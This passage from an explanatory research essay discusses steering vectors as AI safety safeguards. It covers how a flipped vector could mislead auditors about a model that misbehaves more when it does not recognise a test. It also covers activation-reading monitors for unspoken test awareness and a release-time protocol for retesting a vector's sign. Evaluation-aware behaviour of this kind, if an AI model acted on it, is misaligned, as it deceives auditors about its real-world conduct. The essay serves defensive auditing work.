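Auditors who didn't notice the flip would see misbehaviour fall from 5.2% to 2.8%. They would conclude that awareness had not been suppressing misbehaviour, and might expect a rate below 3% in ordinary use, where the true rate is 10%. The increases in misbehaviour that Anthropic reported are some evidence that its vectors had not flipped, since a flipped vector should have made the model behave better.

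Auditors can protect themselves by measuring the model's awareness of being tested as well as its misbehaviour. The easiest way is to count how often the model mentions a test, but a vector might suppress those mentions without removing the awareness. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) offers a way to look for awareness that the model doesn't mention, by training one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description.

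*AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June* reports that, in the audit of Opus 4.6, this tool found awareness in more than 5% of cases on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those 10, the model never mentioned a test. The tool's noise level on ordinary conversations was 4%, so results just above 5% mean little. The measured awareness also changed as predicted under steering and when the auditors edited the tests to look more realistic.

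Making the test more realistic is the more valuable check because it changes the model's input without directly altering its activations. A tool that reads the steered layer may show less awareness after the subtraction even if later layers respond the other way. If more realistic tests led to more misbehaviour while subtracting the vector led to less, the auditors would have good reason to suspect that the vector's sign was wrong. They could also add the vector, which should reduce misbehaviour if its sign is correct. If adding and subtracting both increased misbehaviour, the cause would more likely be damage or a side effect.

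### Testing the sign again at each release

The best reply to these worries is that developers can retest a vector's sign whenever they release a model. If the test takes only an afternoon, they don't need a theory of when vectors flip.

For such a test, the developer fixes the vector, the layer and the working coefficient in advance. The prompts should not have been used to build the vector or choose the layer, and they should include the kind of request the safeguard exists for. The developer samples several answers to each prompt at several coefficients, including zero, the working value, a stronger one and a few negative ones, and then repeats this with random vectors of equal length. Judges score coherence and the other safety behaviours as well as the target behaviour, because steering that increases honesty may make another behaviour worse.

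Ong and colleagues ran experiments close to this design, which give an idea of the computing power needed. They generated 1,920 answers for each vector. Testing all 67 vectors took about 180 to 210 GPU-hours per model, or about three GPU-hours per vector, including the ratings for every behaviour. Their largest model had only 12 billion parameters, and a frontier model would need much more computing power. Even so, a test of a few vectors could fit into a short review. Anthropic set aside 24 hours for an alignment review before it made an early version of Mythos Preview widely available inside the company.

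A refusal vector can work on most prompts and still move many others the wrong way. Suppose it moves 62 of 100 prompts in the right direction and 38 in the wrong one. The standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38/100), or 0.049, so the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 52% to 72%. The developer can be fairly confident that the vector works on most prompts of this kind, but the share it moves the wrong way could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 48%. With 620 successes in 1,000 prompts, the interval for the success rate would narrow to between 59% and 65%, but more than a third of the prompts would still have gone the wrong way.

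Some of those 38 may be noise. If the vector reliably worked on 24% of prompts and did nothing on the rest, half of the rest would still shift in the intended direction by chance, and the total would again be 62%. Sampling more answers per prompt would show whether the vector does nothing on many inputs or makes the answers worse, which is an important difference for a safeguard.

To be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of prompts are reversed, a developer must test about 60 prompts and find no reversals. For a limit of 1%, the number is about 300. None of the multiple-choice vectors in the earlier sections comes close to this standard on average.

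If the test reveals a flip, changing the sign of the coefficient may not repair the safeguard. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, steering strongly with a refusal vector lowered refusal whether the coefficient was positive or negative. Re-extracting the vector and testing the new one is safer. A retest quite reliably catches a general reversal after an update, but it covers only the prompts the developer thought to include. It could miss a reversal confined to a rare kind of request, or to inputs that the model classifies as real use rather than a test.

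### How developers rate these tools

Developers now focus mostly on monitoring and investigation. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely, towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Two of its priorities are monitoring misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

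One reason for the change is that a model's written reasoning has become a less reliable guide to its thinking. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitors that read activations could partly make up for this. Anthropic already runs some in production, based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

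Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how the team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly on practical safety problems and measure progress by experiment. A fixed steering vector could still meet that standard, but its developer would have to show that it improves safety in the model people actually use.
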